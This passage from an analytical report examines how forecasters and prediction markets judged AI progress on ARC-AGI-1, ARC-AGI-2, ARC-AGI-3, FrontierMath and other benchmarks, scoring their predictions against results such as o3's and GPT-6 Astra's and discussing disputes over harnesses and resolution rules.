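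With that check, the method can solve a puzzle even when few of its programs are correct. If one program in a thousand is correct, a set of 128 will include a correct one 12% of the time, and a set of 5,000 will include one 99% of the time. JWS reports that Greenblatt's method scored only 26% on held-out puzzles when it was limited to about 128 programs per puzzle. GPT-4o already had some of the ability, but testing it with a single answer per puzzle hardly showed it.

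The AI researcher Buck Shlegeris announced Greenblatt's 50% as a large improvement on the record of 34%. This comparison was a mistake, because the record was for the private set and Greenblatt had used 100 random puzzles from the public evaluation set. His method could not run on the private set because it needed the internet and more than 12 hours. ARC Prize later verified the method at 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private set. Greenblatt had estimated a standard error of 5 points for his sample, so luck may explain part of the drop from 50%. The lower score was still impressive, about the same as the 43% that MindsAI had reached on the private set by that summer.

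Greenblatt therefore predicted that a substantial effort to bring out a model's abilities could "massively improve" its ARC scores, perhaps without making it better at more important tasks. The first part soon proved correct. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% on the semi-private puzzles by the end of that year's contest.

### Who solved the puzzles?

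JWS thought most of the credit belonged to Greenblatt, who had designed the prompts, the text formats and the selection of programs. Greenblatt replied that this was extremely implausible, since the same procedure with GPT-2 or GPT-3 would solve almost nothing. Mitchell objected that needing thousands of guesses goes against the spirit of the test, much as chess programs win by looking at far more moves than a human player does.

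The argument affected a play-money market on Manifold, *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024?*, which had 54 traders and at one point stood at 28%. The threshold was more than 50% in the title but "at least 50%" in the description, and Greenblatt had reported exactly 50%. Traders then argued over whether GPT-4o or Greenblatt's script had solved the puzzles. The market's creator decided to follow the public leaderboard, which accepted such hybrid methods but listed this one at 42%. A trader who had forecast the result perfectly could still have lost, depending on how any of these points was settled.

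### The recorded forecasts

Only a few people gave numerical forecasts for when an AI would reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1, on two nearly identical Metaculus questions. *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* opened in July 2024 and had four forecasters. Their median was 8 July 2026, and the middle half of their forecast ran from June 2025 to March 2028. *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* had six forecasters, with a median of February 2026 and a middle half from June 2025 to January 2027. They gave an 8.1% chance that an AI would reach 85% before October 2024.

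Greenblatt opened a Manifold market with much more detailed rules, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, which attracted 66 traders. It allowed any commercial model but set a cost limit "roughly in line" with the $10,000 on the public leaderboard. A method counted from the day someone first reported it. Greenblatt would reject solutions that did much worse on the semi-private puzzles, and he admitted it was unclear how the cost limit should apply to a private model with no public price.

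The largest market, Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, had 202 traders and stood at 49% on 16 December 2024. A "yes" resolution required a score of at least 85% on the private set, and the market's creator promised to keep that threshold even if the organisers changed theirs.

That was a bold forecast, since the best score in the 2024 contest was 53.5%. One trader bought when the market's probability was 54%, after reading a paper on test-time training that reported scores of 53% with one model and 61.9% in combination with another method. Those scores were on the public puzzles, which were easier than the private ones the market was about. Another trader expected a score of 85% when programs were scoring about 30%. Asked to justify this, the trader called the reasoning "vibes based" and mentioned how easy the tasks were and the huge sums going into AI.

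### o3's scores

On 18 December 2024, ARC Prize still said that new ideas were needed. Two days later it published *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), with results for o3, OpenAI's new reasoning model. OpenAI had asked for tests at two levels of computation, with 6 and 1,024 attempts at each puzzle.

| Set | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens | Cost at $80 per million tokens |
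|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 |
| Semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 |
| Public evaluation | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $8,880 |
| Public evaluation | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 |

The run that scored 75.7% stayed within the $10,000 limit and took first place on the public leaderboard. The run that scored 87.5% used about 172 times as much computation. At these prices, the first run cost $27 a puzzle and the second $4,560, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

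The size of the jump depends on the starting point. The rise to 75.7% was 4.08 in log-odds from GPT-4o's 5%, but only 0.99 from Berman's 53.6%. For comparison, Minerva raised the MATH record by 2.61. OpenAI had also trained the model on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, which are meant for that purpose. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much of the score depended on it.

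The public could not buy this model either. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that the released version was not the one ARC Prize had tested. The difference between versions presumably explains why Chollet and colleagues list o3 at only 53% on the same benchmark.

### Chollet's reaction

Chollet called o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. He also said that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. It had failed to solve about 9% of the public puzzles even with 1,024 attempts.

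Chollet thought o3 supported his argument about scaling, because more computation alone could not have brought GPT-4 to these scores. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, but he speculated that it writes out many possible chains of reasoning and searches among them, probably using another model to judge which are promising. That would be a form of the program synthesis he had said was missing, with ordinary language in place of code.

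Chollet was right that ordinary language models lacked something, but he underestimated how soon a company would add it. He had doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year, and o3 scored 87.5% in just over six months. He could object that the fair score is 75.7%, which o3 reached at lower cost, or that o3 is more than a language model. But Patel had told him in June that believers in scaling expected such an addition to language models and thought it would be easy.

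### One result under three sets of rules

| Question | Condition | Relevant result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, four forecasters | 85% on ARC | 87.5% | Achieved on 20 December 2024 |
| Greenblatt's market | 85% on the public set for about $10,000, by 1 January 2025 | 82.8% | No |
| Grand-prize market | 85% on the private set, by the end of 2025 | None, because the contest excluded o3 | No winner |

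Metaculus counted the expensive run. The date was about 18 months before the four forecasters' median and six months before their lower quartile. On the other question, the date falls at about the 14th percentile of the six forecasters' distribution, assuming they spread their probability evenly between October 2024 and June 2025. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but neither miss was extreme. At most ten people made these forecasts, which is too few to show a general tendency.

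Greenblatt's market resolved to no for 1 January 2025. A trader pointed out that o3 had passed 85% only at a cost far above the limit. The cheaper run fell 2.2 points short of 85%, or about nine of the 400 puzzles.

Even the cheaper run was within the cost limit only under some price lists. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives the original cost of the 82.8% run as $6,677. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the prices of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, and its page still lists that run at $66,772, ten times as much. At that rate the 75.7% run would have cost about $20,000, twice the leaderboard's limit. In December 2025 ARC Prize moved to $80 per million tokens, which brings both runs back under the limit. Greenblatt had foreseen this difficulty with unpriced models, but it did not change his market's result for 2024.

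*ARC-AGI-3* reports that no team reached the 85% threshold for the grand prize in 2024 or 2025, so the market should resolve to no. However, the 2025 result is weak evidence about the original puzzles, because ARC Prize had moved the prize to the harder ARC-AGI-2. Manifold added "v1, 2024 dataset" to the market's title to clarify that the question was still about the original benchmark, and traders still gave yes a 12% chance in October 2025.

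With a no outcome, the earlier price of 49% gives a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for a coin flip. The traders may have been too optimistic, but their forecast was not clearly unreasonable. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that a large ensemble of the contest's entries could already score 81% on the private set, four points short of the prize threshold. An entry might have reached that threshold if the same contest had run for another year.

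## Predictions about ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, 2025 to 2026

o3's scores in December 2024 left ARC-AGI-1 with little room to distinguish newer models. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The best models started near zero on both, but forecasters had already seen scores rise from low starting points on MATH and ARC-AGI-1.

### Harder puzzles, then games without instructions

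ARC-AGI-2 kept its predecessor's coloured grids and small number of examples. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, most of the older puzzles needed only one or two steps of reasoning, and brute-force search worked on them given enough computing power. Chollet and colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021. They dropped puzzles that near-trivial methods could solve and wrote new ones that usually combine several rules.

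The invented puzzle in which colours spread downwards could become an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle if even-numbered colours spread upwards instead and every colour stopped when it met another. Each rule is easy to understand, but a solver who misses one will get some cells wrong and score zero on the puzzle.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people took about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts, so ARC Prize lists the human score as 100%, although the average tester solved about 60%. The best AI score at launch was about 4%, low enough that Chollet and colleagues treated it as probable noise.

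ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions, then use what it has learned on harder levels. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best AI score at launch, 0.37%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%, and Grok-4.20 with zero. After ARC Prize changed the scoring in April, the best launch score rose to about 0.5%.

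### Forecasts for the 2025 contest

A forecast of the top score on ARC-AGI-2 can refer to either the winning score in the yearly prize contest or the best score of any model at any cost. In the contest, open-source programs run offline on about $50 of computing per submission, or $0.42 per puzzle. At the end of 2025, the winning contest score was 24%, and the best score of any model, including the private models of large companies, was about 54%.

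Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score >=50% in 2025?*, priced at 17% on 14 July 2025, was about the contest, which the title alone didn't make clear. One trader bet on no before learning from another that only cheap, open-source entries counted. Another bettor, who became suspicious when the price did not move in response to xAI's new commercial model, Grok 4, admitted elsewhere to misreading the terms in the same way.

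The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03%. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, and MindsAI, which had held the record when the ARC-AGI-1 contest began, came third with 12.64%. ARC Prize counted 1,455 teams and put the winner's cost at $0.20 per puzzle, less than half the limit. The Manifold market's 17% forecast gives a Brier score of 0.03, which is good, but the contest had been running for more than three months when the market gave that figure.

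Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, asked forecasters to predict the winning score. Its question, *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025), opened on 18 July with eight ranges to choose from. In its final forecast, the crowd gave a 54% chance to the range from 20% to 30%, where the winning score fell. It gave 28% to the next range up, 13% to the next one down, and very little to the rest.

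Assuming the crowd spread its probability evenly within each range, its median was between 26% and 27%, and the actual score fell a little below the 40th percentile of its forecast. The crowd therefore expected slightly faster progress than occurred, but the difference was too small to matter.

However, the 54% dates from the night of 3 November, when the question closed, and ARC Prize had been showing provisional standings throughout the contest. Forecasters mainly had to guess how much those scores would change on the private puzzles, which was much easier than predicting in March how far a 4% score would rise. The crowd did well, but it was small, with 17 people making 50 forecasts.

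### What people expected of the best models on ARC-AGI-2

Manifold's *Will the ARC Prize Foundation succeed at making a new benchmark*, a market set up before the launch, was about whether the foundation could build a test that was easy for people but still hard for the most capable AI models available. It would resolve to yes if, three months after the announcement, the best AI score was less than half the human level. The market's creator took the human level to be 60%, which put the threshold at 30%, and decided to ignore costs because OpenAI had spent so much on o3's first run.

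The released version of o3 scored 3.0% in April, and no model came near 30% by late June, so ARC Prize had met the condition. The market's probability was still 88% on 14 September, but the market had only 29 traders, so this probably reflects neglect more than doubt.

In the comments, one trader offered to bet on no at 80%, then at 90% because three months was not long, but made the bolder prediction that AI might reach 50% by the end of the year. Another was willing to bet against that at about even odds. The best published score on 1 January 2026 was about 54%, so the first trader was right by about four points, and even odds seem reasonable given how close the result was.

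In spring 2025, a sceptic of near-term AGI wrote that it would be no surprise if the top ARC-AGI-2 score were still below 60% at the start of 2026. When a reader pointed out in January that it had reached 54%, the writer replied that this was indeed below 60%, "although only by 6%". The prediction was correct, but it is hard to give it much credit, because someone could call an outcome unsurprising whether they gave it a 30% chance or a 90% chance. The writer also expected the models of 2027 to be only somewhat better than those of 2025, and ARC-AGI-2 scores soon stopped fitting that expectation.

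| Date | Best score of any model on ARC-AGI-2 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 4% | −3.18 |
| 1 January 2026 | about 54% | 0.16 |
| February 2026 | 84.6% (Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think) | 1.70 |
| September 2026 | 95.0% (in a table published by OpenAI) | 2.94 |

The rise of 3.34 in log-odds during the first nine months was larger than Minerva's on MATH. By mid-February the record was far above 60%, so the sceptic's prediction would have failed if its deadline had been six weeks later. The last figure calls for slightly more caution than the others because it comes from a company that sells models, but the February score alone leaves little doubt that models improved quickly.

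Manifold's market *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* covered the period before April 2026. It is only a comparison case, because scores were no longer near zero when traders were betting on it. The price fell from 32% on 7 March to 18% on 24 March, but the shorter time left would have lowered it even without news. If a qualifying score was equally likely on any day, a 32% chance with about 25 days left would shrink to about 12% with eight days left. The price of 18% therefore implies that traders had become slightly more hopeful about each remaining day.

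### How the games turn actions into a score

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to forecast because its score depends on efficiency as well as success. The score for a completed level is the squared ratio of human actions to AI actions. A system that takes 26% more actions than the human baseline scores about 63%, and one that takes twice as many as the baseline scores 25%. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize planned to stop a system after five times the human number of actions, so a completed level would score at least 4%.

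Halving the number of actions quadruples the score. A model that already completes most levels, but with too many actions, can go from a few percent to a respectable score by using fewer, without solving anything new. Models could not yet improve this way at launch, because scores below 1% mean that they completed hardly any levels.

ARC Prize at first set a demanding human baseline for each game, the second-best result among ten people playing for the first time. A player could not earn more than 100% on a level. One trader on Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* finished a game's eight levels in 469 actions, against a baseline of 577. The trader scored only 76.6%, because slower play on two or so levels lowered the total while faster play on the others earned no bonus.

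In April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player and let a single level earn up to 115%, so that a good result on one level could partly make up for a bad one on another. ARC Prize put the net effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That hardly matters for a forecast about reaching 50%, but it is more than the best model had scored in March. The creator of Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* was annoyed because people had already traded under the old rules, but switched to the new ones since ARC Prize does not publish the private-game results needed to calculate scores under the old rules.

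### Forecasts for ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize (2026) announced the benchmark with scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for frontier AI. Outside developers were already building harnesses, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize excluded custom harnesses from its main leaderboard, but at launch, according to The Decoder, it expected the best ideas in them to eventually become part of the models, as written-out reasoning had. That prediction has no date or threshold, so nobody can score it, though the events of July and September fit it rather well.

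The traders on Manifold gave numbers, mostly between one and three months after the launch.

| Question | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will a model reach 50% before July 2026? | 15% on 17 June | No |
| Will a model reach 50% before January 2027? | 52% on 17 June | Yes, on 3 September |
| Will OpenAI be the first lab to reach 50%? | 32% on 1 May | Apparently yes |
| Will a model match or beat the human baseline in 2026? | 16% on 1 May | Depends on the harness and the wording |

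Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, about four times the previous record. The record in June was therefore at most about 8%, so the traders made their forecast when scores were still near zero. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% on 3 September. If the traders' probability for the second half of 2026 is spread evenly over those months, 3 September fell at about the 28th percentile of their forecast. Progress was somewhat faster than their median, which was near the end of the year, but well within the range they thought likely.

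This forecast was much better than the one Hypermind's crowd made for MATH in 2021, even though the jump was larger. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from 0.5% at launch to 62.7% in September, an increase of 5.8 in log-odds in just over five months. The comparison is loose, because an ARC-AGI-3 score is not a share of tasks solved. The traders avoided the narrow range that made the MATH forecast fail. They thought a score of 50% by the end of the year was about as likely as not, but also gave a 19% chance that reaching it would take until July 2027 or later.

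Individual traders were less careful. One expected AI to complete nearly all the games by the end of 2026, but inefficiently, scoring between 4% and 25%. Under the squared formula, that range means taking two to five times as many actions as the human baseline. Opus 5 scored above that range in July. Another trader gave less than a 1% chance that a model would match the human baseline in 2026.

Traders on Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* gave OpenAI only a small lead over Anthropic, at 26%, and Google, at 23%. They also debated how the market should treat harnesses. A developer had reported about 80% on the public games using Claude Opus 4.6 with a fairly simple harness, and the market's creator did not want the outcome to depend on who first submitted a harness for checking. Another trader replied that nobody could define a harness objectively, and that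 the market should count whichever lab's model appeared on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard.

### Why 62.7% and 99.9% are different results

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of scores for the same model, published on the same day. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When the conversation gets long, this harness uses compaction, which condenses the earlier part so the model can still use it.

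| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter | Cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |

The two famous figures come from different effort settings. At the same setting (high), the harness accounts for a 45-point gap. More reasoning also made the runs cheaper, because Astra needed fewer actions and so made fewer requests.

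The argument over harnesses had started in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI measured 38.3% with reasoning retained and compaction enabled, above Opus 5's 30.16%. The choice of harness therefore changed which company appeared to be ahead.

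OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings enabled. The example illustrates OpenAI's complaint that a player who forgets every earlier thought after each move will explore the same things repeatedly.

Chollet partly accepted the complaint. He ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but he considered general settings fair if a company did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offered them to all its customers. He admitted that comparisons are less equal when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable as long as the settings and costs are public.

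That distinction is reasonable because custom harnesses can produce high scores that mean little. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A Manifold trader who had heard of a similar figure took it as proof that the benchmark was easy to game, but didn't mention the 0% score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported score of 100% from July 2026, but that score is for the public demonstration games, which developers can study in advance.

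Astra's 99.9% is much stronger evidence than that, since ARC Prize ran the test itself on games that are not public. It measures what customers can get from the model with OpenAI's own settings. The 62.7% is comparable to other companies' Standard scores, and is safer for judging forecasts made when every model was tested under the same conditions. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%. The difference between the two figures does not represent progress over time.

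The choice between the two scores doesn't affect the market on reaching 50%, because both are high enough, but it could decide the market on human scores. A trader in that market had found that ARC Prize defines the human baseline as 100%, which puts Astra 0.1 points short on its best run and far short on the Standard harness. But ARC Prize also writes that Astra "surpasses the human baseline in action efficiency", because it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The market's rule requires a score at or above the baseline "as evaluated by the creators of the benchmark", and either statement could be taken as that evaluation.

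### The grand prize before 2027

Manifold's market *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* stood at 45% on 17 June 2026, up from an earlier 30%. This seems very high, since the prize required a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2 from a cheap, open-source program, and the last winner had scored 24%. An automated trader made the same argument, estimated the chance at about 12%, and bet on no.

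The bot's argument omits a change in the rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* states that the grand prize will go to the top score because 2026 is the last year of the official ARC-AGI-2 contest. First place is worth $425,000, subject to conditions such as publishing the code. Reaching 85% now earns a separate $200,000 bonus, which ARC Prize intends to carry over to 2027 if nobody wins it.

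The market's rules conflict on whether it can resolve to yes without a score of 85%. The main rule requires a winning score of at least 85%. Under another, if the threshold changes, the deciding factor is a binding commitment to pay the prize "labelled the ARC Grand Prize". If the bot's 12% estimate was right, a price of 45% implies that traders saw about a 38% chance that the market would resolve to yes even if nobody reached 85%. The price is therefore a poor measure of how fast they expected small open programs to improve.

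There is some evidence of that improvement. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes combining NVARC's winning entry with a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain the examples. The combination scored 31.53% on the 2026 contest's provisional leaderboard, which was above the 2025 winning score but still more than 50 points short of the bonus.

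ARC Prize set the entry deadline for 2 November 2026 and plans to announce the results on 4 December. If it keeps to that schedule and pays the top team as promised, the market's creator will have to choose between the two rules in the last weeks of the year.

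## Forecasts for FrontierMath and other hard tests since late 2024

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems on which the best language models scored 2%. Expert mathematicians typically need hours or days to solve one problem, according to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). Every answer is a definite object, such as a number or a matrix, so a program can check it. Someone who hasn't done the mathematics is meant to have less than a 1% chance of guessing the right answer.

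Epoch AI puts roughly 25% of FrontierMath's problems at undergraduate level, 50% at graduate level and 25% at research level.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared the 2% record, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 1%. On a test of a few hundred problems, that is a difference of only a few correct answers, and each score came from a single run. In an extra test with five attempts at each of four problems, o1-preview solved some of them more reliably than the other models. Binksmith and colleagues therefore told forecasters to expect o1-preview to score better after more trials.

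### What the mathematicians expected

Epoch AI asked three Fields medalists (Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers and Richard Borcherds) and the olympiad coach Evan Chen to look at the FrontierMath problems. All four called them exceptionally challenging. Tao thought that in the near term, solving them would take either a real expert in the field or someone like a graduate student working with an AI and algebra software.

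About a month later, OpenAI reported that its model o3 had solved roughly a quarter of the problems. Tao had given no date or score, so the result does not clearly refute his forecast. A model could also score 25% by solving the easiest quarter of the test, and he was probably thinking of harder problems.

In interviews with Epoch AI, Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at mathematical research in about ten years. He remembered strong chess players wrongly telling him that computers would soon stop improving. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years, though he agreed that a decade might be enough with a huge investment.

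None of these dates has passed. They can't be converted into FrontierMath scores, because a model may find the right number without being able to write a proof, and research also involves choosing which questions to ask.

### One median from two different forecasts

AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers about AI, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The survey asked them to forecast, among other things, the best score on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%.

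The respondents were not typical. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X posts. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* adds that Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and Peter Wildeford, all well known for their work on AI, shared their forecasts, so some of their followers may have joined. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

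OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, while the survey was open. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 forecast before the announcement and 275 after, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Two-thirds of them therefore answered when the record on the test was about 24%, no longer near zero.

Epoch AI writes that the median forecast made before o3 was "around 30% below" the result of 40.7%, and that the median made after o3 was about 10% too high. These must be percentage points. A forecast 30% below 40.7% in relative terms would have been 28%, but Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's score of 24% had already exceeded the earlier median.

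| When people answered | Record at the time | Median forecast | Result | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | 2% | about 11% | 40.7% | −30 |
| After o3 | about 24% | about 51% | 40.7% | +10 |
| Both groups together | | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 |

The combined median was so accurate because the two groups erred in opposite directions and the second was twice as large. If the survey had closed on 19 December, its forecast would have been 11%, which would have been too low within a day.

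The first group expected the log-odds to rise by 1.8 over the year, but they rose by 3.5. That is a large underestimate for a group that expected AI to progress unusually fast, although the survey's readers were not all equally bullish.

Cotra, who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence, registered her forecasts on 13 December. She later found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in the survey but underestimated it on FrontierMath. She still finished third, so good answers on other questions could make up for the handicap of forecasting before o3.

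### Whether people made too much of o3

The second group expected the record to more than double in a year. The Epoch AI analyst who reviewed the survey had been even more optimistic. In May 2025 he expected the score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast, because a model that solved all the undergraduate and graduate problems would score that much.

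He gives two reasons for his mistake. The difficulty levels do not neatly separate the problems models can solve from those they can't, partly because a model can sometimes find an answer by an informal argument that skips the hard part. He also thinks he read too much into o3's jump.

However, some of the apparent overestimate comes from the starting score. The survey organisers estimated the 24% from OpenAI's own tests, adjusting for uncertainty about cost. The final 40.7% came from Epoch AI's tests, which often give lower scores. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was about 18.7%.

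The second group's forecast implied a rise of 1.19 in log-odds from 24%. The same rise from 18.7% leads to 43%, about two points above the result. This calculation may understate the forecasters' error, because the lower score may partly reflect the difference between the announced and released versions of o3. But it suggests that they misjudged the starting point more than the pace of progress.

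They also had reason to distrust o3's score. OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a set of 50 that Epoch AI held back. This access does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the institute's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role, which the institute received only shortly before the o3 announcement. Anyone forecasting in early December therefore lacked this evidence of a leading company's interest in the test.

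### How the markets moved

The first version of Manifold's market on the same question, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, divided the possible scores into five ranges, the highest of which was 30% to 100%. Whoever chose the ranges evidently saw no need to subdivide scores above 30%. By 18 January 2025, traders had given the top range an 89% probability, and Manifold directed them to a new market with better ranges.

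Traders became less optimistic as the year went on. On 29 October, traders in Manifold's new market gave a 57% chance to a final score below 35% and only a 9% chance to one between 40% and 45%, where the score ended. The result was at about the 74th percentile of their forecast, well within the normal range, but they had only two months left to predict.

Their caution was understandable. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reported that the best single run so far had scored 29%. More hopefully, it also reported that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once across all models and runs. If a model can solve a problem occasionally, a later one may well solve it reliably. Minerva's many attempts at MATH had given a similar hint in 2022.

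Other traders bet on a much higher threshold. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* stood at 31% on 30 November 2024, three weeks before o3 was announced. This was a bold forecast when the best score on the test was 2%, and much bolder than the survey's early median. A similar Manifold market with a deadline a year later, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?*, stood at 58% in July 2025.

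Scores did not reach 85% by the end of 2025, so Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved to no. By September 2026, a model had solved nearly all of a harder set of problems that Epoch AI added later. The model can probably pass 85% on the original problems too, in which case both Manifold markets should resolve to yes. The early price of 31% would then have a Brier score of 0.48, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, but a forecaster who relied on the survey's early median would have done even worse.

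Traders also had to guess how many of the problems were faulty, since a model can't get credit for a correct solution when the answer key is wrong. One trader commenting on the 2027 market cited an error rate of about 5%, and a Metaculus forecaster put it at 10%. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of those errors may have been harmless, but 2025 models might have scored noticeably higher on a test without errors, and the survey's median of 40% would then have been too low.

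### The survey's other benchmarks

The other four benchmarks in the AI Digest survey did not start near zero and are included for comparison. Cybench has 40 tasks from cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer work such as editing slides. SWE-bench Verified tests the ability to repair real software. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1.

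| Benchmark | Score given to respondents | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |

For FrontierMath, 76.5% of the respondents' intervals contained the result. Across all five benchmarks, about 81% did, almost exactly what one would expect from calibrated forecasters. The respondents allowed for much more uncertainty than the 2021 MATH forecasters had. The 81% figure may slightly overstate how well they did, because fewer than half of them gave an interval, and Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after first publishing its review.

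Cybench was the largest miss among the four. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations from respondents and found two likely causes. Some respondents cited the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to withhold high scores to avoid scrutiny, since a model that does well on Cybench may also be good at real attacks.

The survey's organisers also mistakenly told respondents that the record was 35%. They didn't know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured o1 at 45%. The median forecast was a rise of 1.11 in log-odds. The same rise from 45% would have given a forecast of 71%, which would have removed almost half of the error.

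On OSWorld, the optimists treated the tasks as engineering problems that time and effort would solve. The pessimists thought the tasks required understanding images of the screen, which language models did badly. Epoch AI considers that worry overstated because a model can do much of the work through text commands. The score at the end of 2025 is hard to interpret because it was for a somewhat different test. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about 10% depend on live web pages.

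SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case of forecasters overestimating progress. They argued that reasoning models were well suited to the tasks, that companies were working hard to raise this score, and that scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once they reach the middle of the S-curve. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, also predicted too high a score. It forecast 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

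Epoch AI found the shortfall puzzling because it thought only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, too few to hold scores down to 80%. In February 2026, however, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that always wrote correct code might score only about 84%. The respondents' forecast of 88% was apparently higher than a model could fairly score, but their arguments about the models may have been sound.

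The RE-Bench forecast was almost exact, though the result covers only five of the seven problems. The result comes from Gemini 3 Pro because nobody had tested two other strong models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Some respondents predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven problems, probably because they overlooked that there was a limit.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the rest, but across the benchmarks the two groups were about equally accurate.

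### Tier 4 and Humanity's Last Exam

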